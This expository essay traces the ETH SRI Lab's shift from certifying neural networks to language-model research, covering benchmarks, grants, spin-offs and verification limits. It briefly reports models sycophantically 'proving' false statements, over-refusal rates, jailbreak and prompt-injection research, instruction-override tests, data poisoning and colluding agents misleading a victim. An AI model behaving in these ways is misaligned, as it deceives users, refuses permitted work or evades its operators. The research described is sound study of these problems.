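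Dekoninck and colleagues found strongly inflated test scores in several popular models, including versions of Mistral, Llama and Yi, and in the top three models on a public leaderboard for open models. They call this contamination and define it by its effect on scores, so a model that saw the test questions but learned nothing from them does not count as contaminated.

The result depends on the reference models. If they have memorised the benchmark to a similar degree, the curve already includes the inflation and ConStat misses it. The method can also wrongly flag an uncontaminated model if the second set measures a slightly different skill, which is most likely when that set is another benchmark.

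### The AI Act as a set of tests

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires, for example, that high-risk systems reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not specify which test to run or what score is enough. COMPL-AI, published that October by researchers from ETH, INSAIT and the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow, was an attempt to fill this gap for language models.

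COMPL-AI derives 18 technical requirements from six principles behind the EU AI Act, such as transparency and technical robustness, and assigns 27 existing benchmarks to those requirements. The robustness tests, for instance, check whether a model's answers stay the same when someone rewords the question or adds typing errors. Some cybersecurity tests check whether a user's message can override the operator's instructions. Each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and COMPL-AI averages the scores for each requirement.

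The researchers tested 12 models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, areas that developers had worked on less than general ability. Reuters reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest overall average, 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 on discriminatory output, and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 on resistance to having its instructions overridden.

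This kind of average is a poor measure of compliance. A model that scores 1.0 on privacy and 0.5 on discrimination has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on both, but a good record on one legal duty does not excuse a breach of another. The scores also have no legal threshold, so nobody can say whether 0.46 is a violation. They are more useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses.

Several duties cannot be measured by testing a model. Explainability has no accepted test because researchers do not agree on what counts as a correct explanation of a model's output. For copyright, a test can check whether a model reproduces passages from well-known books, but a model that reproduces none may still have been trained on them unlawfully. Questioning the finished model cannot establish how much energy the developer used or where the training data came from. Human oversight depends on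 the organisation that uses the system, so the same model could comply in one hospital and not in another.

Fairness tests have a different weakness, since a developer can train a model on a fixed list of questions until it passes. The lab's 2026 paper *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* is about generating such questions adaptively.

### Mathematics

MathArena, which the lab introduced in 2025, deals with contamination by testing models on each year's new mathematics competition problems as soon as they appear. Many competitions have numerical answers, which a program can score. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. Using this method, Mislav Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues found strong signs that models had an unfair advantage on the American competition AIME's 2024 problems, which had been online for a year.

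A new problem may still resemble an old one, and a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Proof or Bluff* (2025), from largely the same team, tested the models' reasoning. The researchers gave the leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require complete proofs, within hours of the problems' release. Human experts marked the solutions on the competition's scale of seven points per problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 percent, and every other model scored less than 5 percent.

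Many of the same models did very well in competitions that require only a numerical answer. In the proofs, the expert markers found steps without justification and claims that a model had checked only in small cases. The researchers also had language models mark the proofs, and these awarded up to 20 times as many points as the experts did, so automatic marking would have hidden the proofs' weaknesses.

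*BrokenMath*, posted in October 2025, tests what a model does when asked to prove a false statement. A simple example would be that the sum of two odd numbers is always odd. Ivo Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev took problems from 2025 competitions, used a language model to turn each one into a plausible false statement, and had an expert check the results. An answer counts as sycophantic if the model "proves" the false statement without noticing the error. The best model, GPT-5, did this 29 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V3.1 did it 70 percent of the time. Telling DeepSeek to check the statement first roughly halved its rate.

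Like the coding agents that tried to repair a reported bug that did not exist, the model works from a false assumption in the request. But the 29 percent mixes deference to the user with lack of mathematical ability. GPT-5 solved only 58 percent of the original problems, so it may have accepted some false statements because the mathematics was too hard for it. A language model judged the answers, which is easier than marking a proof because the judge is told that the statement is false.

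The olympiad scores in *Proof or Bluff* were out of date within four months. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, models had proved major open problems. By the time *BrokenMath* appeared as a spotlight paper at a 2026 conference, newer models had replaced GPT-5, the model in its headline result.

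The original measurements, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of about 25 percent in March 2025, are still correct, but they no longer show what language models can do. The lab's 2021 theorem on interval analysis still holds for every ReLU network, including those not yet built. However, that theorem concerned three points on a line, while the olympiad scores described the strongest public models at the time.

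## Grants, companies and careers

The lab could have turned to language models for financial reasons. Funders might have preferred the new subject, a company might have promised a profit, or students might have expected better jobs. The grants are the easiest evidence to check, and the best-documented one was for certification.

### A grant for certification

In March 2022 the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research on behalf of the European Union, announced its 2021 Consolidator Grants. Its *ERC Consolidator Grants 2021 List of Principal Investigators* (2022) includes Vechev's project, "SafeAI: Certified Safe, Fair and Robust Artificial Intelligence". The council chose 313 of 2,652 proposals, according to SwissCore's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2021 and Switzerland*. Vechev told The Recursive that his group would spend five years on methods for certifying models, on training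 models that can be certified, and on theory, but he did not mention language models.

Switzerland funded the SafeAI project. Talks between Switzerland and the European Union had broken down in 2021, so grant winners at Swiss universities could receive EU money only if they moved to an institution in an eligible country. The Swiss government offered to fund those who stayed, and its State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation, SERI (2022), lists 2,206,600 Swiss francs for SafeAI.

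The lab also used the SafeAI grant for work outside certification. The paper on using GPT-4 to infer personal details from Reddit comments acknowledges the grant under contract number MB22.00088, as does the paper comparing certified training methods. The 2024 paper on stealing watermarks credits a SERI-funded ERC Consolidator Grant without naming the project, but it is almost certainly SafeAI, the only such grant Vechev has.

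An acknowledgement does not show how much a grant contributed, which could range from a single conference trip to a student's whole salary. But the shared contract number shows that a project with "certified" in its title could support research on a privacy attack. The ERC lets researchers propose their own subjects, and the Swiss authorities evidently did not hold Vechev to the details of his proposal.

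The number of certification preprints halved in 2022 and never recovered. If funders had decided what the lab worked on, that number should have grown after the award. The grant may still have kept this work going for longer than it would have lasted otherwise.

The lab had also taken up a major new subject during an earlier ERC grant for different work. Vechev's first ERC grant, from a 2015 call and worth €1.5 million, funded BIGCODE, a project on learning from large collections of program code. The lab started certifying neural networks in 2018, while BIGCODE was still running. BIGCODE was nearly finished in March 2021.

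An interview also suggests that Vechev still planned to pursue the work labelled "certified" when he applied for SafeAI in the 2021 round. In the European Research Council's *Building the next generation AI systems* (2021), the interviewer asked him about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Vechev replied that his own approach, which combined symbolic search with learning from data, was "significantly superior", and that models like GPT-3 "completely fail when tasks require abstraction and reasoning".

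### European, Bulgarian and industry money

The lab also received money through ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists ELSA's three "grand challenges" as "Robustness guarantees and certification", collaborative learning with private data, and human oversight of decisions. Cybersecurity is one of the project's six areas of application.

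The comparison of certified training methods and the benchmark that attacks web back ends written by language models with working exploits both acknowledge ELSA. The benchmark fits the cybersecurity part of the ELSA programme.

INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute that Vechev founded in partnership with ETH and EPFL in Lausanne, is another source of support. Bulgaria's Ministry of Education and Science helps to fund INSAIT and also appears in the acknowledgements of the certified training comparison. INSAIT's profile page, *Prof. Martin Vechev*, lists ten of his papers for 2025, including workshop papers. Five are about language models, two about certification, two about recovering data from gradients and one about quantum computing. All six entries for 2026 are about language models or the handling of mathematical texts.

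Besides funding the lab, INSAIT employs researchers who write papers with people in Zurich. Nikola Konstantinov, a former postdoctoral researcher in the lab, now has a tenure-track position at INSAIT. The extra researchers may have sped up the growth in language-model papers, but INSAIT also supported certification research, including the work on smoothing the loss.

Companies were interested in certification too. During his doctorate on provable guarantees, Müller worked with Porsche, Mercedes, Airbus and the Swiss railway company SBB, according to LogicStar's *Mark Müller*. These companies build or run machines that can kill people when they fail, so guarantees have an obvious appeal. Vechev lists faculty research awards from Google and Facebook, both of which now develop language models, but gives no dates or subjects. The acknowledgements described here, from four papers, include no thanks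 to companies.

Funders gave the lab enough freedom to move away from certification, which a stricter grant would not have done, but the evidence does not suggest that they pushed it to do so.

### What the companies sold

A commercial motive is more plausible, because people from the lab have founded many companies. The table covers six of its spin-offs.

| Company | Founders from the lab | What it sold or sells | Dates and outcome |
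|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | Vechev, Raychev | A tool that finds likely faults in code | Founded 2016, bought by Snyk in 2020 |
| ChainSecurity | Vechev, Tsankov | Audits of blockchain programs, with formal verification | Founded 2017, team joined PwC in 2020 |
| LatticeFlow | Vechev, Tsankov, Bielik | Technical assessments of AI systems | Founded 2020 |
| Invariant Labs | Fischer, Beurer-Kellner, Balunović | Monitoring and rules for agents | Founded 2024, bought by Snyk in 2025 |
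| LogicStar | Raychev, Müller | AI agents that work on code | – |
| NetFabric | Bichsel, Bühler | AI for computer systems | – |

DeepCode grew out of the BIGCODE research. Vechev and his doctoral student Veselin Raychev had a prototype in 2013, three years before the company existed, according to Global University Venturing. The tool learned which code patterns tend to be mistakes by analyzing open-source programs, and it suggested repairs. Vechev compared it to Grammarly, which does the same for English sentences. It could miss mistakes, so it offered no formal guarantee.

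Snyk, a company that sells security tools to programmers, bought DeepCode. It announced the purchase on 23 September 2020 in *Accelerating our developer-first vision with DeepCode*. The deal closed on 5 November, according to VISCHER (2021), a law firm that advised Snyk.

ChainSecurity is the main counterexample to the idea that nobody pays for proofs. Its customers wrote smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. PwC Switzerland (2020) described the company's tools as able to verify formally that a contract follows its owner's business logic. Hubert Ritzdorf, its chief technology officer, gave CoinDesk an example of what can go wrong: a bug in a stablecoin, a digital currency backed by other assets, could let someone create coins with no backing. The property to prove is that, at all times,

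$$\text{value of coins in circulation} \;\le\; \text{value of collateral held}.$$

A standard proof starts by checking that this holds when the contract is new and both sides are zero. It then checks that no operation in the contract can make it false, whatever amounts the user chooses. Paying in collateral worth 100 francs and receiving 100 francs' worth of coins raises both sides equally. If the withdrawal operation returned the collateral without destroying the coins, the proof would fail there. Once every operation passes, the property holds after any sequence of them. (This assumes that the collateral keeps its value, which no proof about the program can establish.)

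Smart contracts suit this method unusually well. They are often short and hard to change after launch, mistakes can be very expensive, and the owner can state exactly what must never happen. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for when a photograph shows a stop sign, so certificates for image classifiers cover only small changes to a given picture.

Even in blockchain security, not every customer wanted proofs. ChainSecurity worked with more than 75 companies in just over two years, but that figure includes ordinary technical audits. The chief operating officer of CertiK, another blockchain security company, told CoinDesk that the projects asking for formal verification tended to have the best-equipped teams and enough capital.

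Whether PwC bought ChainSecurity is also unclear. Vechev and Petar Tsankov, another founder, write that PwC acquired it in January 2020. PwC announced only that the team was joining its Swiss firm, and a PwC spokesperson denied that there had been an acquisition, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Blockchain-enabled Smart Contract Auditing Solution Developer ChainSecurity Partners PwC*. CoinDesk called the deal "an acquisition in all but name" and reported that seven engineers had moved to PwC.

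The arrangement did not last. The Org's career profiles, *Matthias Egli* and *Hubert Ritzdorf*, list ChainSecurity's former operating and technology chiefs as back at the company from April 2021. ChainSecurity's current home page, *High-assurance audits trusted by Tier-1 DeFi*, describes a founder-led firm in which two auditors review each project independently and a third expert challenges their findings. The page advertises this human review and does not mention formal verification.

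In 2020, Tsankov and Vechev founded LatticeFlow with Pavol Bielik, a former doctoral student, and Andreas Krause, another ETH professor. Tsankov and Vechev were also among the six people who wrote *AI2*, the lab's first paper on certification. About six months after its founding, the company had raised $2.8 million from two venture capital investors (ETH Zurich, 2021).

LatticeFlow AI, as the company now calls itself, sells technical assessments to businesses that must manage AI risks and comply with regulation, although its founders were as well placed as anyone to sell certificates for neural networks. The company also helped develop COMPL-AI, the tests based on the AI Act. Tsankov's page at the SRI Lab mentions a survey he was running to learn which tasks machine-learning teams found hardest and which tools would help them. Customers who are asked this may well want something other than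 certificates.

Invariant Labs, which turned the lab's language-model research into a business, became a separate company in 2024, and Snyk bought it in June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Besides the Guardrails rules for agents, it had a dashboard that shows what an agent is doing, a relay that applies an operator's rules without changing the agent's code, and a scanner for poisoned tools. In Snyk's announcement (2025), Fischer said agents needed "stronger security guarantees than traditional approaches". A rule that blocks an action can provide such a guarantee, but most of the company's products were for monitoring and testing.

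Snyk bought both of the companies from the lab that have clearly been sold. It already knew the founders' research group when it bought Invariant Labs, and Raychev had been Snyk's head of AI. The two purchases are therefore weaker evidence of general demand than sales to two unrelated buyers would be.

Of the six companies, only ChainSecurity is known for formal guarantees. Six is too small a sample to establish what sells, particularly as several of the companies share founders. The record also omits any ideas for certification companies that the lab's members considered and dropped.

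### Where former researchers went

The SRI Lab's website lists 19 former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with their later jobs, as of spring 2025 at the latest. The list does not include thesis subjects, so the next table sorts people by their main research subject at the lab. A few could go in another row. Dana Drachsler-Cohen, for example, helped write *AI2* but worked more on programs and smart contracts.

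| Main research at the lab | Professor | Other research post | Company founder | Company employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of neural networks | Singh | Baader, Gehr | Balunović, Mirman, Müller | – |
| Programs, smart contracts, learning from code | Drachsler-Cohen, Misailovic | – | Bielik, Raychev, Tsankov | Dan, Dimitrov |
| Networks, privacy, quantum computing and other | Konstantinov | Ivanov | Bichsel, Bühler | Birkner, Steffen |

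Several researchers who worked on certification went on to posts in academia and industry. Gagandeep Singh, who worked on DeepPoly, became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois and shared a major dissertation award. Baader and Timon Gehr kept research posts at the lab. Müller also had one while serving as LogicStar's chief technology officer.

Three of the six certification researchers founded companies, compared with five of the other thirteen. This difference means very little, because if the eight founders were picked at random from the 19 people, three or more would be certification researchers about half the time. Founding a company was the most common outcome on the list, and most of these founders had chosen their research subjects long before ChatGPT.

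Among the certification researchers, Mislav Balunović co-founded a company that monitors agents, and Müller co-founded one that builds them. Their training was evidently useful outside certification, but neither company's main product is a certificate for neural networks. A student who noticed this might reasonably have concluded that working on language models was a quicker way to start a company.

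Some master's students took part in the lab's commercial work through their theses. The SRI Lab lists 14 past theses at DeepCode, four at Snyk and 11 at LatticeFlow. Several of these students stayed on as employees. Three others, who had written their theses at ETH, became blockchain security engineers at ChainSecurity.

The careers table cannot show whether working on language models led to better jobs, because everyone in it took up their main subject before the lab changed focus. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner, who moved to language models early and then sold a company, are not among the 19. Their success is striking, but one company is too little evidence to answer the question. The table also omits salaries and declined job offers.

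### Testing the timing

The sale of DeepCode closed in November 2020, but most of the lab's preprints of 2021 were still about certification, which fell by half only in 2022. The lab may still have concluded from the sale that tools without guarantees pay better than proofs, since some of the 2021 projects were probably under way before it. However, that incentive doesn't readily explain why part of the work that replaced certification was research on recovering data from federated learning, which had no obvious buyer.

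Invariant Labs came too late to have started the lab's shift to language models. By February 2024, more than a year before Snyk bought the company, most of the lab's new preprints were already about language models. The company followed the research, as DeepCode had followed its prototype. Some of its founders may have had a company in mind much earlier, but the publication record can't show whether they did.

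The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the most promising date for explaining the lab's shift to language models by incentives, but it cannot separate incentives from other motives because it affected them all at once. Within months, anyone in the field could see that investors and employers wanted people who understood language models. The lab's output changed about a year after the release, roughly the time a group needs to finish old projects and start new ones. The delay would have been the same if the researchers had simply found the new models more interesting, or thought them more important to make safe.

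It also doesn't explain why work on LMQL began before the release, or why certification was already declining by then. If incentives caused either change, they must have been visible earlier, perhaps through the growing use of models that write code.

Incentives should also have affected Vechev's students more than Vechev himself. He had a permanent professorship, a five-year grant and a record of successful companies, so an unfashionable subject was less of a risk for him. A doctoral student has about four years to become employable. Consistent with this, newcomers were the first authors of most of the language-model papers of 2024. But new students often start on new subjects whatever the job market is like, and the lab chose which thesis topics to offer them. Mao, the newcomer who chose certification, was an exception.

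The subjects of the new papers offer a little more evidence, because a desire to start companies would explain some of them better than others. Research on securing agents and on code security led towards products. Work on stealing watermarks, marking olympiad proofs and comparing models on new mathematics problems did not lead directly to products, although it attracts attention, which helps with jobs and funding.

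A proper test would compare, for example, students who began at other verification labs in 2021 and 2022 and stayed with certification with those who moved to language models. If both groups ended up with similar jobs, career incentives would look weak. If those who moved did much better, that would still not prove that they moved for the sake of their careers.

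## How the lab chooses problems, and what other verification groups did

Vechev's group changed subject several times before it took up language models. All five of his 2012 papers listed in dblp are about concurrency, the study of programs in which several processes run at once. The last papers on that subject appeared in 2018, the year of *AI2*. Papers on computer networks and smart contracts stop after 2022. Certification work shrank over the same period, but dblp still lists it in 2025. The group's earlier changes of subject make this decline less surprising.

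### Old methods in new places

In several of its earlier moves, the group applied a method from program analysis to a kind of system that few people had analysed that way. One such method is race detection, which finds bugs where the result depends on which of two events happens first, for example when a visitor clicks a button before the script behind it has loaded. Vechev and his co-authors looked for races in web applications in 2012, in event-driven programs in 2013, and in Android apps and software-defined networks (networks controlled by a central program) in 2015.

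Certification began in much the same way. From 2015 to 2018, Gagandeep Singh, Markus Püschel and Vechev worked on faster abstract interpretation for ordinary programs. Such an analysis might prove that a counter always stays below the length of a list, so the program never reads past the end. In 2019 the three and Timon Gehr published DeepPoly, which computes bounds for neurons instead of program variables. In 2020 Vechev gave an invited talk at POPL, a programming languages conference, titled "Can Programming Languages Research impact Deep Learning 2.0?" Judging by the title, he started from the method and asked where it could be useful.

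The table lists seven subjects in rough order of appearance.

| Subject | Early paper in Vechev's list | System | Related company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Races in web applications, 2012 | EventRacer | – |
| Models of code | Code completion, 2014 | JSNice | DeepCode |
| Computer networks | Races in software-defined networks, 2015 | NetComplete | – |
| Smart contracts | Securify, 2018 | Securify, VerX | ChainSecurity |
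| Certification | *AI2*, 2018 | ERAN | LatticeFlow |
| Quantum programming | Silq, 2020 | Silq | – |
| Large language models | LMQL, 2023 | LMQL | Invariant Labs, LogicStar |

The group usually took up problems early but was seldom the first to do so. Quipper and Q# existed before its quantum programming language, Silq, although INSAIT credits the group with the first high-level one. Silq's novelty was that it automatically undoes the steps that produced a program's temporary values. Quantum programs need this because simply discarding those values can disturb the rest of the computation.

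A table like this also overrepresents successful subjects. Vechev co-wrote papers on matching DNA sequences to genome graphs in 2020 and 2022, and one on training control policies in simulation in 2021, but neither subject led to a company or a large body of work.

The SRI Lab comes closest to stating a rule for choosing problems on its thesis topics page, where it encourages students "towards real-world impact" and describes its open-source systems as widely used in industry and academia. By that rule, language models were an obvious choice in 2023, when a tool for them could presumably reach far more people than a verifier for image classifiers.

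### A return to models of code, in part

LMQL was the group's first project on large language models, but Vechev had used small ones since 2014. In *Code completion with statistical language models*, a programmer leaves a gap in a program and the tool proposes the missing calls to a library. An analysis of existing code first collects the sequences of calls that programs make on each object, even when unrelated lines come between them. A language model then learns which sequences are common. The simplest kind looks only at the two previous calls, so a sequence *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c<sub>m</sub>* has probability

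$$P(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(c_i \mid c_{i-2},\, c_{i-1}).$$

Suppose *open* followed by *read* occurs 100 times in the collected code, and the next call is *close* in 80 cases and another *read* in 20. The model then gives *close* a probability of 0.8.

Type-constrained decoding (2025) divides the work similarly, using a language model to determine what code is likely and a program analysis to determine what code is legal. Another 2014 paper applied statistical translation, then the standard method for human languages, to programming languages. The 2026 experiments on translating C into Rust use much stronger models for the same task.

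The lab also continued to work on code. Debin (2018) predicted names and types that compilation had removed from programs, TFix (2021) repaired code with a transformer, and a 2022 paper by Jingxuan He, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Vechev examined bug detectors that learn from data. In 2023, He and Vechev continued this research with better models when they trained language models to write more secure code. Veselin Raychev, the first author of the 2014 paper, had left to build DeepCode but co-authored BaxBench in 2025.

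But only seven of at least 29 papers on language models from 2023 to 2025 are mainly about code. Most of the others, such as those on personal details in forum comments, watermarks and contamination, draw little on programming-language research and are a real break from the lab's earlier work.

In 2014 the group could train its own language model for code as well as anyone could. By 2023 companies had models that no university could match, and the group mostly constrained, attacked or tested models that others had built. Even BgGPT, a Bulgarian model that Vechev and Raychev helped develop in 2024, extends an existing model trained mainly on English.

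The start of the lab's turn to language models fits the preference Vechev expressed in 2021 for combining learning with symbolic search. That preference might well explain LMQL, but it explains the later work on watermarks or privacy less well.

### Reasons that members have given

In February 2023, two months after the LMQL preprint, Vechev was still arguing for guarantees. In *Technical Perspective* (Vechev, 2023), he called methods for establishing them "critical, especially for domains where safety and security are paramount". He also noted that most work so far had dealt with changes to a model's inputs, and included natural language among the areas of application.

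Vechev's *Technical Perspective* is a one-page commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, on a paper by Samuel Drews and others about data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. If up to 10 of 1,000 training examples may be fake, there are more than 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose which ones, and each choice may lead to a different trained model. As with images, a proof has to cover all the possibilities at once. Nothing in the commentary suggests that Vechev was losing interest in proofs, though he may have written it months before it appeared.

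Members of the lab wrote openly about the weaknesses of certification. Mark Niklas Müller and his co-authors, including Vechev, wrote in the abstract of *Robust and Accurate* (2022) that randomized smoothing reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures so much that it was "severely limiting" the method's "real-world utility". The abstract appears in ETH Zurich's list of Müller's publications. Another 2022 abstract described branch-and-bound as increasingly ineffective on larger and harder networks. Both papers then offer a remedy, and researchers routinely open a paper with the weakness they plan to address. So although these criticisms were sincere reasons to improve certification, they are poor evidence that anyone wanted to stop working on it.

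The same is true of the doctoral theses. *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks*, which Vechev examined, proves an impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations and positive results about more precise ones. The title of Balunović (2024), *Formal and Statistical Certification of Robustness and Fairness for AI*, mentions only the older subject, but Balunović had already co-written the study of what GPT-4 infers from Reddit comments when ETH received the thesis in August 2024.

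None of these documents explains the change of subject. Vechev's interviews of 2021 and 2022 came too early to cover it, and the other interviews on the lab's news page appear to be older still, judging by their place in the list. Müller's page at the SRI Lab describes his move from certification to language models without giving a reason. A member may have explained the change in a talk or in the closing chapter of a thesis. Without such a statement, any motive has to be inferred from dates, subjects and careers.

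### Singh's departure and Tramèr's arrival

One possible cause of the drop in certification preprints is Singh's departure for the University of Illinois. Vechev posted ten of these preprints in 2021 and five in 2022. Singh co-authored three of the ten and none of the five, so his departure could directly account for a drop of up to three papers. It can't explain what the rest of the group did next.

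Florian Tramèr came to ETH in 2022, after a doctorate at Stanford and a year at Google Brain. He leads the SPY Lab and, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*, studies the worst-case behaviour of large language models from an attacker's point of view. Much of the SRI Lab's work moved toward a similar subject, and the timing suggests a possible connection.

However, the SRI Lab was already studying attacks. It posted a preprint on recovering private data from gradients in November 2021, and the syllabus for its course that autumn lists a lecture on attacks against federated learning. dblp lists no joint paper by Vechev and Tramèr from 2022 to 2025.

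Tramèr's influence is easier to see in agent security. His group built AgentDojo with the three SRI Lab members who founded Invariant Labs. Schmidt Sciences calls Tramèr a co-founder of the company, but the company's own page lists him as an adviser. The SRI Lab later added agent security to its teaching. Its 2023 and 2024 courses each ended with a single lecture on language models, while the 2025 course had a session that covered prompt injection and agent security. Tramèr probably mattered for this work, but LMQL and the early work on secure code do not seem to have depended on him.

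### Groups that moved towards language models

Other groups that had certified networks before 2022 faced the same choice. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University helped develop both certified training and randomized smoothing. In July 2023 he and his co-authors published a widely discussed attack that automatically searches for text strings that make chatbots answer harmful requests. Matt Fredrikson, one of the co-authors, later served on Balunović's thesis committee. The attack appeared about three months before most of the SRI Lab's new preprints were about language models, so the Zurich group was not the only one to take up the subject around that time.

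Cho-Jui Hsieh of the University of California, Los Angeles, works on both formal and empirical robustness. *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs* presents Hsieh's joint project with Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois and Kai-Wei Chang. The formal half uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and that won the international competition for such programs every year from 2021 to 2024. The project extended it from ReLU networks to more general functions, which makes it useful for control systems, where the requirement may concern a network together with the machine it controls.

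The half about language models contains no proofs. It covers jailbreaks, watermarks and over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request, such as one for a dark joke. Hsieh and his co-authors built a benchmark of 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are safe. Across the models they tested, refusal rates for safe and toxic prompts had a correlation of 0.878, so most models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more safe ones.

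Hsieh helped build the rival program that kept winning, but still took up language models. That program's success may therefore not explain why the SRI Lab lost interest in verifiers.

### Groups that kept guarantees at the centre

Singh continued to work on abstract interpretation in Illinois. On 23 October 2023, in the same month that the SRI Lab's preprints shifted towards language models, an assistant professor from Illinois, evidently Singh, gave a keynote at SAS 2023, a conference on program analysis. According to the programme page for the talk, *Building Trust and Safety in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (2023), the speaker's long-term goal is to build intelligent systems "with formal guarantees about their behavior and safety". The talk was also meant to cover how to make the analysis accessible to developers with no training in formal methods.

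In a monograph with Zhang and others, Singh (2025) describes three uses for the technique: checking a trained network, guiding its training, and explaining what it computes. The last is a new use for the method that goes beyond robustness. Singh's group has also extended certificates to language models.

In 2017, at Oxford, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska helped write DLV, one of the first programs to verify deep networks. Their research agendas then diverged.

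Huang, now at Liverpool, has explained on a university page why the work changed. Nobody at the SRI Lab seems to have published a similar account. Huang divides the work into four stages, each a response to the limits of the one before. The first, exact verification, was the "gold standard" but did not scale to production networks. The second produced theoretical bounds on a network's error, but these were still loose for large models. The third used statistical guarantees, which scaled better, and the fourth extends certification to language models and agents.

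The third stage relies partly on conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose the set should contain the right label 90 percent of the time, and there are 99 labelled examples. A program scores how badly the model fits each example's true label and takes the 90th-lowest score as a cut-off. For a new input, it keeps every label that scores no worse than the cut-off. If the new inputs come from the same source as the examples, the set contains the right label at least 90 percent of the time on average. This works for a network of any size, but the guarantee doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs.

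In the fourth stage, Huang's group estimates the probability of rare events, including jailbreaks, with funding from a programme led by the UK AI Security Institute. If an agent fails once in a million runs, 10,000 random runs will reveal no failure 99 percent of the time, so the method needs a more efficient way to find failures than random sampling. The resulting estimate of how often the agent fails is useful but weaker than a proof that it never does.

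Huang divides the group's work into successive stages, but its publications don't fit them neatly. The group was still publishing on formal verification in 2025, long after that first stage had supposedly ended. The fourth stage also includes work with no obvious certificate, such as deepfake detection, a benchmark for spatial reasoning and a study of how colluding agents can mislead a victim using only true statements. Huang's stated mission is for every AI system in a safety-critical setting to come with a certification guarantee, but much of the group's recent work resembles the SRI Lab's.

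Kwiatkowska kept closer to proofs by changing the kind of system she studied. Her European grant, from a 2018 call, is for autonomous agents in the older sense of robots and programs that choose actions, not specifically language models with tools. The CORDIS project description, *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, criticises existing robustness work as limited to simple properties and perception tasks. It proposes to verify decisions made under uncertainty and to use game theory to describe how agents interact.

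Slides evidently by Kwiatkowska, published by the Dutch research institute CWI (2025), still have "provable guarantees via formal verification" as their theme. One topic is pre-image approximation, which works backwards from an output to the inputs that produce it, for instance to find every position from which a robot's controller would choose to brake. Another is quantitative verification, which determines the proportion of inputs for which a property holds when it doesn't hold for all of them.

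### What separates the groups

Several groups had doubts about certificates for image classifiers, but they responded differently. Kwiatkowska's project found the properties too simple, and Kwiatkowska responded by proving properties of other systems. Huang found exact methods too slow and responded partly by accepting weaker guarantees. Members of the SRI Lab found the loss of accuracy too large, and the lab mostly turned to other kinds of evidence. Doubt may have made each group more willing to change its research, but it did not determine what the group did next.

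A group's stated aims are not a much better guide to what it works on. Singh and Huang describe formal guarantees as their goal, but Vechev was also calling for them in early 2023, after his group had begun working on language models. Huang's description is also recent, so it may be a result of the group's choices as much as a cause.

The groups' existing skills are a better guide. Kwiatkowska had long worked on verifying probabilistic systems, and a robot's controller can have exact requirements, such as staying a certain distance from a wall. Huang had studied the logic of knowledge and strategy among several agents before DLV, which makes the later interest in collusion less surprising. The SRI Lab had people who knew programming languages, models of code and attacks on privacy, and they could apply that knowledge to language models immediately.

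This explanation is easy to fit after the fact, because every group has several skills and these few groups are not a representative sample. But it accounts for the SRI Lab's choice of first projects, which money and fashion do not. In early 2023, a group that only wanted to join the boom could have started almost anywhere. The lab's first two language-model projects were a programming language for prompts and a method for making generated code more secure.

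## What formal guarantees can offer for frontier models

The lab's image certificates covered every picture in a small region around a photograph. A similar proof for a frontier model would be much more useful, because attackers can send such a model any text they like. But the method does not scale up easily, because some operations inside a language model quickly loosen the bounds the proof relies on, text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, and there is no agreed formal definition of a harmless answer. The guarantees available for large models in 2026 therefore either are statistical or cover the software around the model.

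### Attention

The classifiers in the lab's image work multiply uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, but a transformer, the design behind most large language models, also multiplies them by each other. Its attention layers set how much each token draws on the others, using scores computed from products of two numbers that both depend on the input.

Take one such product, *q* times *k*, with

$$q = 1 + 0.1e, \qquad k = 1 - 0.1e,$$

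where *e* is an unknown number between −1 and 1 that represents the change to the input. The product is 1 − 0.01*e*<sup>2</sup>, so it lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval analysis bounds *q* and *k* separately, each between 0.9 and 1.1, and so places their product between 0.81 and 1.21, a range 40 times too wide.

A zonotope keeps track of the shared unknown by describing every number as a centre plus fixed multiples of unknowns like *e*, called generators. In the product above, the two terms in 0.1*e* cancel. The squared term does not fit this format, so the analysis covers it with a new generator. Attention layers contain many products, and each one makes the description longer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that verifiers limit the number of generators to stay fast, sometimes by removing a few heuristically.

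Attention then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, an operation called softmax. With two tokens whose scores differ by *d*, the first gets the weight 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>), where e is now the constant 2.718. If *d* lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight lies between 0.475 and 0.525. If loose bounds only place *d* between −3 and 3, the weight could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95, and the analysis of the next layer starts with almost no information about which token matters.

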